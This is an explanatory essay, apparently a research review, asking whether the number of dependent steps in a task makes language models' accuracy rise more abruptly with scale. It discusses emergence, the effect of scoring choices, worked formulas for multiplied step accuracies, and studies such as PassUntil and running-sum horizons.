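# Does compositional depth predict abrupt improvement in language models?

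## Counting steps and measuring abruptness

Language models, which are neural networks trained on large collections of text to predict the next word, generally improve as developers enlarge them and train them for longer. On some tasks, however, accuracy stays near zero, or near the level of guessing, over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs quickly. Arithmetic and mathematical word problems are well-known examples, and both take several steps. One explanation for the sudden rise is that a model must get every step right to solve such a problem, so it gets no credit for completing only some of them. If this is right, accuracy should rise more abruptly on tasks with more steps.

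*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) includes a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Answering it takes two lookups, or hops: from Johansson to 1984, and from 1984 to the United States. Researchers call the year, which the question doesn't state, the bridge entity. Column addition also has countable steps. To add 147 and 255, a schoolchild works from the right, adding the digits in each column and any 1 carried from the previous column, and reaches 402 after three columns. Adding two twenty-digit numbers takes twenty columns. The claim under test is that performance improves more abruptly on tasks with more steps, so it should rise more suddenly on four-hop questions than on two-hop questions, and on twenty-digit sums than on three-digit sums.

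### What a scaling curve plots

A scaling curve plots performance against a model's scale. Scale can mean the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the amount of training data, or the training compute, counted in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). The horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, so equal distances along it multiply scale by the same factor. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects scaling curves from five model families, and every point on those curves is a separate model.

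Other curves follow one model while it trains. For example, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) plots Qwen3-14B's benchmark scores against the amount of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. An S-shaped curve and a straight line on the logarithmic axis both fitted those scores well, which illustrates how hard it is to determine a curve's shape from a limited range of data.

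A skill's curve over one training run can differ in shape from its curve across model sizes. For example, every model in a family can learn a skill abruptly during training while final performance rises gradually from one size to the next. Within one run, the number of layers stays fixed, each checkpoint inherits the weights of the previous one, and the researcher can save as many checkpoints as she likes. Across model sizes, each model is trained from scratch, and a family has only a few models. The two largest models in Google's PaLM family have 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, nearly a factor of nine apart, and nobody has observed performance between those sizes.

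Comparisons of abruptness also need a common axis, because the same improvement can span a wider range of compute than of parameters. If a developer trains all model sizes on the same amount of text, compute grows in proportion to parameters. If the text grows in proportion to parameters, compute grows roughly with the square of the parameter count, so a rise that spans a factor of ten in parameters spans a factor of about 100 in compute.

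### Which steps count

Compositional depth, written k, is the number of dependent steps a task requires, each using the result of an earlier one. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) made this idea exact by drawing tasks as computation graphs. Each value an algorithm produces is a node, with arrows leading to it from the values it depends on. The reasoning depth of the graph is the length of its longest path. What they call average parallelism is the number of nodes divided by that depth, and it measures how much of the work can be done in parallel.

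The total amount of work and the longest path can differ greatly. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions. Done one after another, these form a chain of seven steps, but adding the numbers in pairs, and then repeatedly adding the resulting sums in pairs, takes only three rounds. Depth therefore depends on the method used to solve a task, and a network may not have learned the textbook method.

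There is some evidence that the longest chain is the better guide to difficulty. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022) trained transformers on short programs that assign true or false to variables and then ask for the value of one. Accuracy depended on the length of the longest chain of assignments leading to that variable. For a given chain length, accuracy stayed roughly the same when the programs grew to 20 operations, although the training programs had at most 15. The models also learned short chains before longer ones, so depth predicted the order of learning, at least within a training run.

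Even a genuine chain does not always need one network layer per link. Suppose each item in a list points to another item, and the task is to follow k pointers. A transformer can work on all items at once. The first round finds every item's successor, the second combines these into jumps of two, and the third combines those into jumps of four. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proved that the number of layers need only grow with the logarithm of k on a task of this kind, and the transformers it trained on the task followed the same threshold. The required number still grows with k, as *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) also concludes under its own assumptions.

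Large pretrained models may not use more of their layers on problems with more hops. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured which layers contributed to predictions and found no such increase in models such as Llama 3.1 8B. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes a second study with a similar result across model sizes and task difficulties, and notes that both studies averaged their measurements over all the words of the answer. That averaging could hide extra computation on the few words where the chain of hops matters, so the finding is only suggestive.

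Shortcuts also reduce the step count. "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" appear together in many documents, and the United States is a likely answer to any question that asks for a country. A model can therefore answer the Olympics question correctly without retrieving 1984. Yang and colleagues found that 85% of the test queries in an earlier dataset allowed such shortcuts. After they filtered these questions out, the best models still combined two known facts about 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 6% of the time when it was a year. Both kinds of question have k = 2, so any comparison of two-hop with three-hop questions has to account for differences this large between questions of equal depth.

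When language models add, they write the answer from left to right, but carries move from right to left. The first digit of 147 + 293 depends on whether the middle column produces a carry, which it does because 4 + 9 is 13. The sum 147 + 255 is equally long but deeper, because its middle digits sum to 9 and the first digit therefore also depends on the units column. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, showed that Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B did well on the first kind of sum and poorly on the second, as if they looked only one column ahead and guessed when that was not enough.

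Ten of the hundred possible digit pairs sum to 9. With random digits, a given column therefore sums to 9 in a tenth of additions, and two given columns both do so in a hundredth. Even then, a carry passes through only if one arrives from the right, which happens about half the time. Adding digits therefore increases the length of an addition much faster than its depth. A twenty-digit sum has about twenty digits to get right, but usually only short chains of carries.

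### Emergence and the choice of score

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The smaller models' performance curve is flat, so extending it would not have predicted the ability. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) repeats a typical case in which accuracy on one benchmark was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion, and 80% for one with 175 billion. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) objects that the definition concerns only the shape of a graph and leaves out what happens inside the network. Composition is one candidate for what happens inside the network.

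Wei and colleagues suggested that a task with l steps of sequential computation might require a network with at least on the order of l layers. They also remarked that researchers often grade only the final answer to a multi-step problem, so steady progress on the steps could look like a jump.

The argument about layers and the argument about marking count different steps. The first counts the steps in the longest chain, and the work of Sanford and colleagues weakens it, because the number of layers needed grows only logarithmically with the length of that chain. The second counts everything that has to come out right, chained or not, so it applies fully to the twenty digits of a long sum. A network with too few layers cannot do the task at all, whereas a network that suffers only from strict marking is improving all along. Wei and colleagues thought the marking argument incomplete at best,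 because it does not explain why the intermediate steps should rise above chance, and because they had seen emergence on many classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) generalized the point about marking in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* If a model's chance of producing each correct token (a word or piece of a word) rises smoothly with size, its chance of getting an entire string right is roughly the product of those chances, so it stays low and then rises steeply. Counting wrong tokens instead preserves the smooth trend. Small test sets add to the apparent abruptness, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.2% will usually score zero on 100 questions and appear to lack the ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was gradual, without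 the jumps.

The blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023) gives the analogy of an athlete in training who jumps a little higher every week. Her chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle nevertheless rises from almost zero to almost 100% within a short period.

The argument also applies to tasks without multiple steps. Multiple-choice grading gives full credit when the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise, so scores can jump even when the model makes only one choice. Depth is therefore not necessary for an abrupt curve, though it may contribute when present. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that many claimed emergent abilities were measured this way, but they state that they are not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities.

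The usual reply is that the strict score is often the one people care about. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, says that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Windows on Theory adds that a single error in a long chain of reasoning can make everything after it wrong, and that until a model has solved a hard task, often nobody knows how to break it into predictable parts. Wei had also seen no substantial evidence that smooth substitute scores could predict strict ones.

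Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) have since forecast strict scores directly from training compute, in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, their forecasts missed by 5.6 percentage points on average for models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit. But they fitted only models that already scored at least five points above chance, so their method can extend a rise that has begun but can't predict when flat scores will start to rise. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

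Researchers studying depth can set aside much of this dispute. They can keep the strict score, vary the number of steps, and use a measure of the curve's shape to see whether it changes.

### Measuring abruptness

Onset is the scale at which performance first rises clearly above its floor. Transition width is the distance on the logarithmic scale axis between 10% and 90% accuracy, and a narrower transition is more abrupt. If accuracy reaches 10% at one billion parameters and 90% at a hundred billion, the width is two factors of ten, or two decades. If guessing earns points, scores must first be corrected for chance. Krajewski and colleagues subtract the chance score and divide by the difference between 100% and chance, so 25% on a four-option test becomes zero.

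Few published curves run from 10% to 90%. In the example with 1%, 8% and 80%, accuracy passes 10% somewhere between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and the largest model does not reach 90%. Maximum slope, the steepest gain in accuracy per decade (tenfold increase) of scale, can be estimated without covering that range. Between the two larger models, accuracy rose by 72 percentage points over 1.13 decades, an average of 64 points per decade. The maximum slope is at least that high and may be much higher.

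BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tests, has a score of its own, which its 2022 paper *Beyond the Imitation Game* introduced and which usually goes by the name of breakthroughness. Schaeffer and colleagues give the formula under the name "emergence score". With the models in order of size and y<sub>i</sub> as the performance of the i-th model, it is

$$\frac{\operatorname{sign}(\arg\max_i y_i-\arg\min_i y_i)\,(\max_i y_i-\min_i y_i)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_i-y_{i-1})^2}}$$

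The numerator is the total range of performance, with a minus sign if the best-performing model is smaller than the worst-performing one. The denominator is the typical change from one model to the next. The score is high when the total gain is large but most of the changes are tiny.

This score has two faults as a measure of abruptness. It takes into account only the order of the model sizes, so a doubling in size counts the same as a thirteenfold increase. It also depends on how many failing models the researcher includes. Results of 1%, 8% and 80% give a score of about 1.5, but adding two smaller models that each get 1% raises it to about 16, although the rise itself hasn't changed. A task that models master only after many of them have failed will tend to score high for that reason alone.

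A more informative test comes from the formula that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to twelve benchmarks. With Q for accuracy and C for training compute, it reads

$$-\log Q=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \log(-\log Q)=\log A-\alpha\log C$$

A plot of log(−log Q) against log C is then a straight line with slope −α. If the line bends and falls more steeply at some scale, accuracy is rising faster than a single power law allows, and the improvement may be abrupt. The straight line did well in their data. Its forecasts for larger models were off by 2.0 points on average, compared with 2.5 for a more flexible formula with one bend, though the flexible formula was more accurate on several benchmarks. The test fails at the bottom of the curve, where claims of emergence begin, because a measured accuracy of zero has no logarithm.

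Accuracy is 10% when A/C<sup>α</sup> equals 2.30 and 90% when it equals 0.105, a ratio of about 22. The transition from 10% to 90% therefore has a width of log₁₀(22)/α, or about 1.34/α decades of compute. This width depends only on α, so raising A moves the whole curve to the right without making the transition more or less abrupt.

Suppose α = 0.5 and there are two tasks, the second with four times the A of the first. At 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, accuracy is 10%, 48% and 79% on the first task and 0.01%, 5% and 40% on the second. The two curves are equally abrupt, since both take 2.7 decades of compute to rise from 10% to 90%, but the second task needs 16 times as much compute to reach any given accuracy. Someone whose largest model used 100 units would therefore see steady progress on the first task and a sudden take-off on the second.

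## How multiplying step accuracies shapes a scaling curve

When two tasks follow the same power law but one has four times the A of the other, the harder task's accuracy is the easier task's accuracy raised to the fourth power, as if the easier task had to be done correctly four times. A chain of four steps can therefore delay success a great deal without making the rise any more abrupt, depending on how the accuracy of a single step improves with scale.

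### From one step to a whole chain

Suppose a task has k steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and success on one step has no bearing on success at the others. If a single wrong step always spoils the answer, final-answer accuracy is

$$Q=p^k$$

With p at 95%, a model completes ten steps 60% of the time and fifty steps 8% of the time. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) applies this formula, with the same p, to puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves. The formula gives a 20% chance of solving the puzzle with five disks, which takes 31 moves, and a 0.15% chance with seven disks, which takes 127. Adding two disks therefore makes the model fail almost every time, even though its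 accuracy on each move stays the same.

Along a scaling curve, the chain stays fixed and the model varies. The step loss, −ln p, is close to the step's error rate when errors are rare. The loss of the whole chain, −ln Q, is k times the step loss, so the chain's accuracy reaches 10% when the step loss falls to 2.30/k and 90% when it falls to 0.105/k.

For every number of steps k, raising task accuracy from 10% to 90% requires the same 22-fold cut in step loss. The width of this transition depends on how much extra scale the cut takes. Depth changes only where on the step curve the cut begins. A one-step task goes through the transition as step accuracy rises from 10% to 90%, and a ten-step task as it rises from 79% to 99%.

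### Three ways for a step to improve

The three cases below are original worked examples rather than published results. In each, scale is the natural logarithm of model size N, so dividing a width by 2.30 converts it to decades (factors of ten) of model size.

Suppose first that the step loss falls as a power of model size:

$$p=\exp(-cN^{-a}),\qquad p^k=\exp(-kcN^{-a})=\exp\!\left(-c\left(\frac{N}{k^{1/a}}\right)^{-a}\right)$$

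A k-step task at size N then has the same accuracy as a one-step task at size N/k<sup>1/a</sup>. The whole curve moves right by (ln k)/a and keeps its shape, so its width (3.08/a) and maximum slope are the same for every k. With steps of this kind, greater depth delays the rise without making it sharper.

In *Pixel is All You Need*, Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured a step curve of roughly this form in image generators, rather than language models, that read a problem and write out the working entirely as pixels. On text tasks, the error per step fell from 17.4% at 7.6 million parameters to 3.7% at 458 million. A power law fitted to models of up to 130 million parameters predicted the largest model's error to within 2%. The two endpoints give an a of about 0.4. At that value, the transition spans 3.3 orders of magnitude in model size regardless of the number of steps, and matching one-step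 accuracy on a ten-step task requires a model about 300 times as large.

In the same study, accuracy on whole word problems rose faster than this, from 3.7% at 7.6 million parameters to 78.6% at 130 million. Matching that rise would require an a of about 0.9 in the formula above. Accuracy may have risen faster on the steps in word problems than on the average step, or the steps may have depended on one another or differed in difficulty.

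Schaeffer and colleagues used this power-law formula in their argument about strict marking, and they describe its curves for longer answers as sharp. But in this formula, a longer answer only moves the curve to the right. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) cites the similar view that a capability composed of smoothly improving skills will emerge suddenly because their success rates multiply. With power-law steps, any such suddenness comes from where the tested range of model sizes ends.

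If step accuracy follows a logistic curve, a symmetrical S-shape on the logarithmic axis, then p = 1/(1 + N<sup>−a</sup>), where N is measured relative to the size at which the step succeeds half the time. The width is 4.39/a for one step, 3.69/a for two and 3.20/a for ten, and it never falls below 3.08/a for any number of steps. Depth sharpens this curve by at most 30%, and more than half of that comes from adding the second step.

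Further steps make little difference because a long chain succeeds only when step accuracy is already high. Near the top of a logistic curve, the remaining error shrinks almost in proportion to N<sup>−a</sup>, so the logistic case approaches the power-law case as the chain gets longer.

The result is very different if step accuracy rises in a straight line from 0 to 100% along the logarithmic axis. The width, as a share of that range, is 0.9<sup>1/k</sup> − 0.1<sup>1/k</sup>, which is 0.80 for one step and about 0.20 for ten. For long chains it is close to (ln 9)/k, or 2.20/k, so doubling the number of steps roughly halves the width. A straight line reaches 100% at a specific model size, where the step loss falls to zero. The closer a model family gets to that size, the less extra scale it needs to cut the loss 22-fold.

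| Number of steps | Power-law steps (width × a) | Logistic steps (width × a) | Linear steps (share of range) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3.08 | 4.39 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 3.08 | 3.69 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 3.20 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 3.08 | 3.10 | 0.02 |

A linear rise in step accuracy is plausible, since on one Korean benchmark step accuracy rises almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. But a linear trend in the middle of the accuracy range does not show that the trend continues to 100%, and success on long chains depends on step accuracy near 100%.

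Depth can also make a curve less abrupt. If the step loss falls in inverse proportion to ln N, which is slower than any power law, a k-step transition is k times as wide as a one-step transition. If step accuracy levels off at 98%, accuracy cannot exceed 82% on a ten-step task or 36% on a fifty-step task, so neither task completes the transition.

The way step accuracy approaches 100% therefore decides whether depth sharpens the curve. We can picture each step as having a threshold, the model size at which it starts to work. A chain of k steps then works once the model is larger than the highest of its k thresholds, and adding steps pushes that highest threshold up. If the thresholds have a firm upper limit, the highest of many will almost always lie close to that limit, so the transition is narrow. If a few thresholds are extremely high, the highest one varies a lot between problems, so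 the transition is wide. Power-law steps fall exactly between these cases, because their thresholds follow a Gumbel distribution on the logarithmic axis, and the highest of many Gumbel values varies just as much as a single one.

### The PassUntil study

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock Predictable Scaling from Emergent Abilities*, tested the multi-step explanation using a different definition of abruptness. To study the bottom of the curve, where ordinary tests give only zeros, they devised a procedure called PassUntil. It samples answers to a question until it reaches a required number of correct ones, usually one or two, or hits a limit such as 100,000 attempts. The score is the required number of correct answers divided by the expected number of attempts. A model that succeeds once in 50,000 attempts therefore scores 0.002% instead of zero.

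Ordinary testing can miss correct answers that a model produces only rarely. In a pilot experiment, Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, had to name films from emoji descriptions. It got none of the 41 questions right with one sample per question, but with 10,000 samples per question it produced the right title at least once for 31 of them.

Hu and colleagues then trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one series on code and the other on code and text. To predict success rates, they multiplied the probabilities of all tokens in a correct answer, assuming that the loss on every token falls towards zero with the same exponent. This gives what they call the task scaling law, exp(−cN<sup>−α</sup>), which is the power-law case above.

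They fitted the law to the smaller models and used it to forecast the largest. Their closest forecast was on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where their best method predicted a success rate of 5.987% for the code model and the actual rate was 5.990%. A simpler fit to the average score predicted 6.55%, and on the emoji task the best method's forecast was about 19% too high. Still, the forecasts are good evidence that success rates can improve regularly while they are too low for an ordinary test to detect.

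The task scaling law also gave Hu and colleagues a definition of emergence. They plot

$$F(N)=\log(-\log Q(N))$$

against log N, where Q is the success rate. This is the straight-line test for a power law, with model size in place of training compute. They call a downward bend accelerated emergence and a flattening line sub-scaling growth. On this definition an S-shaped accuracy curve isn't emergent merely because it looks steep, since the ordinary task scaling law is also S-shaped.

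Their Theorem 2 states that if every step follows a power law of its own, the whole chain shows sub-scaling growth. To prove it, they add up the losses of the steps:

$$F(N)=\log\left(\sum_i c_iN^{-\alpha_i}\right)$$

At any model size, the steepness of F is an average of the exponents α<sub>i</sub>, with each step weighted by its share of the total loss. Steps with large exponents improve quickly, so their share shrinks and the average moves towards the slowest step's exponent. Hu and colleagues use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that the second derivative of F cannot be negative. This derivative is the weighted variance of the exponents, so the line flattens more when the steps improve at more unequal rates and stays straight when all the exponents are equal.

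For example, suppose two steps have losses 4/N and 1/N<sup>0.25</sup>, where N is model size in arbitrary units. At N = 1 the steepness is 0.85 and the model completes the chain 0.7% of the time. At N = 100 it succeeds 70% of the time, but the second step, whose loss falls more slowly, accounts for almost nine-tenths of the total loss, and the steepness has dropped to 0.33. Getting from 70% to 90% takes a further 80-fold increase in size. The second step is the easier one at N = 1, where the model gets it right 37% of the time and the first step only 2% of the time, but it becomes the harder one as N grows.

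However, the line can flatten even when a task has only one step. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted −log Q as the sum of two power laws, one in the number of parameters and one in the amount of training data. If a developer enlarges the model without adding data, the data term eventually limits accuracy in the same way as a slow step.

If all k steps are identical, F for the chain is F for one step plus log k, whether or not the steps follow a power law. Adding a constant raises the curve without changing its shape, so on this measure a chain of any depth accelerates exactly when its steps do. Theorem 2 thus shows that multiplying power-law steps cannot create acceleration. Tasks with many steps may still accelerate, because their steps might not follow power laws.

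Hu and colleagues did find acceleration on five of eight BIG-bench tasks, where F bent downwards. Each task requires a model to pick up an unusual pattern from four examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On the other three tasks, the smallest one or two models never succeeded, even with 100,000 attempts per question, and the researchers left those tasks for later work. One of the three, which involved reversing a sequence, showed a slight flattening that they thought might come from its several steps. Copying a short list, by contrast, was among the tasks that accelerated, and it doesn't seem to involve a long chain of dependent steps.

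They propose that a model may contain several competing circuits, each a part of the network that can solve the task in its own way. In their Theorem 3, each circuit follows a power law and the success rate is that of the best one, so F is the lowest of several straight lines. F bends downwards where a circuit that starts badly but improves quickly overtakes one that works fairly well in small models but improves slowly. In a chain, by contrast, the step that improves slowest holds back the success rate.

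The evidence for this is thin. Hu and colleagues fitted a smoothed mixture of two circuits to the curves, and it fit better than a straight line. But the mixture has four free parameters to the line's two, and they had only seven model sizes to fit. They did not look for the circuits inside the networks, and they describe their own validation as superficial.

### When multiplying steps does sharpen the curve

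The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues on the blog Windows on Theory that real tasks, particularly those involving reasoning, often require success at several things at once, which makes the success curve much sharper. He compares this to tossing k coins that must all come up heads. As each coin's probability of heads rises, the probability that all k come up heads stays low for a long time and then climbs steeply.

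Barak is right that adding coins sharpens the transition. He plots the result against p and against log p. On the log p axis, the transition from 10% to 90% is 2.20/k wide, so ten coins give a transition exactly a tenth as wide as one coin does. On the p axis, the widths are those of the linear steps in the table above. Neither axis shows model size, so applying the result to a scaling curve requires assuming that step accuracy, or its logarithm, rises at a steady rate with the logarithm of model size. If the step loss follows a power law instead, log p changes ever more slowly as models grow, and this slowdown exactly cancels the sharpening.

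The plot that Hu and colleagues use allows a direct comparison of the two arguments. In that plot, the transition from 10% to 90% is a horizontal band 3.08 units high, and the line for F has to fall through it. Adding steps raises the line by log k, so a later part of it crosses the band. If the line is straight, the width of the transition doesn't change. If the line gets steeper with scale, as it does for logistic steps, the transition becomes narrower, and if the line flattens, the transition becomes wider.

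So depth can narrow the transition without changing the shape of F. Hu and colleagues are right that the line has no new bend, and Barak is right that accuracy rises over a narrower range whenever step accuracy approaches 100% fast enough. For power-law steps, depth only delays the transition by both measures. A researcher can predict which of these will happen from a model family's step curve, but not from final-answer accuracy alone, because a steep rise could come from many ordinary steps with a large exponent or from a few steps that accelerate.

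### When errors cluster

The formula p<sup>k</sup> assumes independent errors, but some problems are likely to be harder than others at every step. Suppose a model gets every step right on 90% of problems and every step wrong on the rest. Its accuracy is 90% both on individual steps and on ten-step problems, whereas independent errors would give 35% on ten-step problems. For a given step accuracy, more problems are free of errors when the errors are concentrated in a few problems.

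*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* instead treats the independence formula as an upper bound, on the grounds that an error at one step makes the next step harder. This bound can fail if p is the average accuracy over all steps. Under strict marking, a chain fails at its first error, so later errors lower the average accuracy without lowering the share of flawless chains. If p is instead each step's accuracy given that all earlier steps were right, the product of these accuracies is exactly the share of flawless chains, with or without independence.

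Unequal difficulty can matter a lot for long chains. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines a related problem, in which a model makes repeated attempts and needs only one to succeed. The failure rate on any single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over many problems can fall much more slowly, as a power law, if enough of the problems have success rates close to zero.

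The same reasoning applies to chains, with success and failure swapped. If step accuracy is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across problems, average accuracy on ten-step problems is 1 in 11, with nearly all the successes coming from the easiest problems. Raising the average step accuracy of 50% to the tenth power would give only about 1 in 1,000.

Clustering also affects whether depth sharpens the scaling curve, even when the average one-step curve is the same. Suppose the steps follow a power law, and their difficulty c has an exponential distribution, with many easy values and a few very hard ones. The average one-step curve is then exactly the logistic curve. If all the steps of a problem share the same c, adding steps moves every problem's curve right by the same distance, so the average curve also moves right and its width stays at 4.39/a. If each step has its own c, the earlier calculation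 for logistic steps applies, and the width falls towards 3.08/a as steps are added.

This averaging also complicates the evidence for accelerated emergence. Because the logistic curve bends downwards when plotted as F, performance on a test set with easy and hard questions can appear to accelerate even if the model improves on each question at an ordinary power-law rate. Hu and colleagues fitted their eight tasks using average scores, assuming that questions written to test a single skill would differ little in difficulty. If difficulty varied more than they assumed, some of the bending could come from the mixture of questions rather than from competing circuits.

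Chains can also do worse than the formula predicts. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) had models assess the risk of bias in medical trials, where ten of the questions depend on earlier answers. The models respected 68.18%, 80.83% and 98.88% of these dependencies, and raising those figures to the tenth power predicts that 2.17%, 11.90% and 89.35% of trials would be entirely consistent. The observed rates were slightly lower, at 0%, 8.80% and 88.99%. The paper points to correlated errors and to differences in the number of usable trials. Another possible reason is that some of the ten questions were harder than others for every trial. If a model gets one question right 60% of the time and another 100% of the time, it gets both right 60% of the time, less than the 64% predicted from its average of 80%. These figures alone can't separate the effect of uneven difficulty from that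 of correlated errors, so how much errors cluster has to be measured.

### Guessing and small test sets

Guessing can make an ordinary power law look like accelerated emergence. On a four-option test, a model that can solve a share Q of the problems and guesses the rest scores 0.25 + 0.75Q. While Q is tiny, the score stays near 25% and the line for F is flat. As Q grows, the line bends downwards, even if Q follows the task scaling law exactly. Hu and colleagues therefore use PassUntil only on tasks where guessing doesn't raise the score. To correct for guessing, Krajewski and colleagues estimate the chance score by training ten very small models and averaging their results.

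This correction removes the false bend but not the noise. On 100 four-option questions, the score of a model that only guesses has a standard error of about 4.3 points, so another model must score roughly 34% to be clearly better than guessing, which corresponds to solving about 12% of the problems. Without guessing, a model that can solve 3% of problems has a 95% chance of getting at least one of 100 questions right. Improvement therefore becomes visible later on a multiple-choice test than on one with open answers, even when the underlying skill is the same. Adding steps to a multiple-choice problem makes it harder to solve but no harder to guess, so scores on a deeper task can stay near chance for longer as models scale.

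The number of questions in a test limits how low an accuracy researchers can measure. Schaeffer and colleagues define a test's resolution as one divided by the number of questions. When they generated extra arithmetic questions, all four GPT-3 models they tested scored above chance, including those that had seemed unable to do the tasks.

With power-law steps, increasing a test from 100 to 10,000 questions reveals the first successes in a model smaller by a factor of only 2<sup>1/a</sup>, or about six when a is 0.4. This is because accuracy reaches one in n when the loss of the whole chain has fallen to ln n, and ln 10,000 is only twice ln 100. The factor is the same for every depth, so a small test does not in itself make deeper tasks look more abrupt. But deeper tasks start to improve at larger model sizes, so in a family of fixed sizes more of the models will score zero on them.

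Hu and colleagues could measure very low success rates because they sampled each question up to 100,000 times, but each of their eight tasks had only 20 questions. A few unusually easy questions could account for most of a small model's successes. Sampling the same questions more would not show whether the curve looks the same on others, so checking that would require new questions.

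## Whether errors in real chains multiply

The formula p<sup>k</sup> assumes that a model is as reliable on the fiftieth step as on the first, and that errors on different steps are unrelated. When a model writes out its steps, researchers can check both assumptions by grading each step as well as the final answer.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round. They fixed a success rate s and asked how many steps a model can complete at that rate. If step accuracy is constant and independent, and the model never corrects a mistake, their Proposition 1 gives the length as

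$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps, ten times as long, yet a short test would barely detect the difference in accuracy. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is. If a model starts at one step, the length it can complete half the time doubles at regular intervals when its step accuracy rises over those intervals from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%, with each gain smaller than the last.

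They describe the horizon as growing sharply once step accuracy passes about 80%, but they measure that growth against step accuracy, not model size. The horizon is inversely proportional to the step loss, so if the step loss falls as a power of model size, the horizon grows as a power of model size, with no sudden rise.

### Keeping a running total

To test the assumptions, Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which each step is easy and the model does not have to plan or use knowledge beyond what it is given. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. They tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, and instructed the models to report each total without writing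 out any working.

All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had kept an error-free total in fewer than half of its runs. A 50% horizon of 15 turns, meaning that half the runs are still error-free at that point, corresponds to an average step accuracy of 95.5%. A model that stayed at 99% would have had a horizon of 69 turns.

The first turn makes the task look easier than it is. The total starts at zero, so the model only has to look up a number and repeat it. Later turns require real addition, usually with larger totals. Sinha and colleagues also found that models did much better on lookups alone, or on additions alone, than on the two together.

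Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The researchers marked a turn correct if the model had correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early error did not by itself make later turns wrong. The decline could have come from the conversation getting longer or from the model's own errors within it. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100.

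Both causes contributed. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, and it fell further as the share of errors in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. They suggest it arises because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is most likely to continue with more mistakes.

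However, self-conditioning cannot explain why flawless runs became rare, because the model has no mistakes of its own to imitate until it makes its first error. The short horizons must come from later steps being harder than the first, whether because of the addition, the larger totals or the longer conversation.

Self-conditioning does distort the average step accuracy. Suppose a model gets 98% of steps right until its first error and 60% afterwards. Over 50 steps, 36% of its runs will have no errors. But its average accuracy over all steps is 84%, and if we estimated the share of error-free runs by raising that average to the fiftieth power, we would get only about 0.02%.

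When the history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 of a conversation rose steadily with model size, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. Those three were still less accurate when the history contained errors, so size alone did not remove self-conditioning.

Earlier errors had less effect on reasoning models, which write out extended working before each answer. The accuracy of Qwen3's reasoning versions at turn 100 hardly changed even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training rewards correct answers, which may weaken the tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. They also worked out each turn afresh, and Sinha and colleagues saw no references to earlier answers in the working they inspected. Removing old turns from the conversation helped ordinary models too, but asking models to check their previous totals gave mixed results,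 partly because the checks contained errors.

The researchers also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by reading annotated records of failed runs by AI agents, models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. They estimated that failures resembling self-conditioning made up roughly 20% of the total on GAIA (a set of questions for AI assistants), 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on simulated household tasks. These estimates are rough because whether a step was correct is often a matter of judgement in such tasks.

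In a final experiment, models received many words at once and had to give only the sum. GPT-5 could add lists of up to 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the formula, these lengths correspond to one error in about 9,800, 1,900 and 540 steps. The true error rates could be higher, because a reasoning model may correct an error before it answers.

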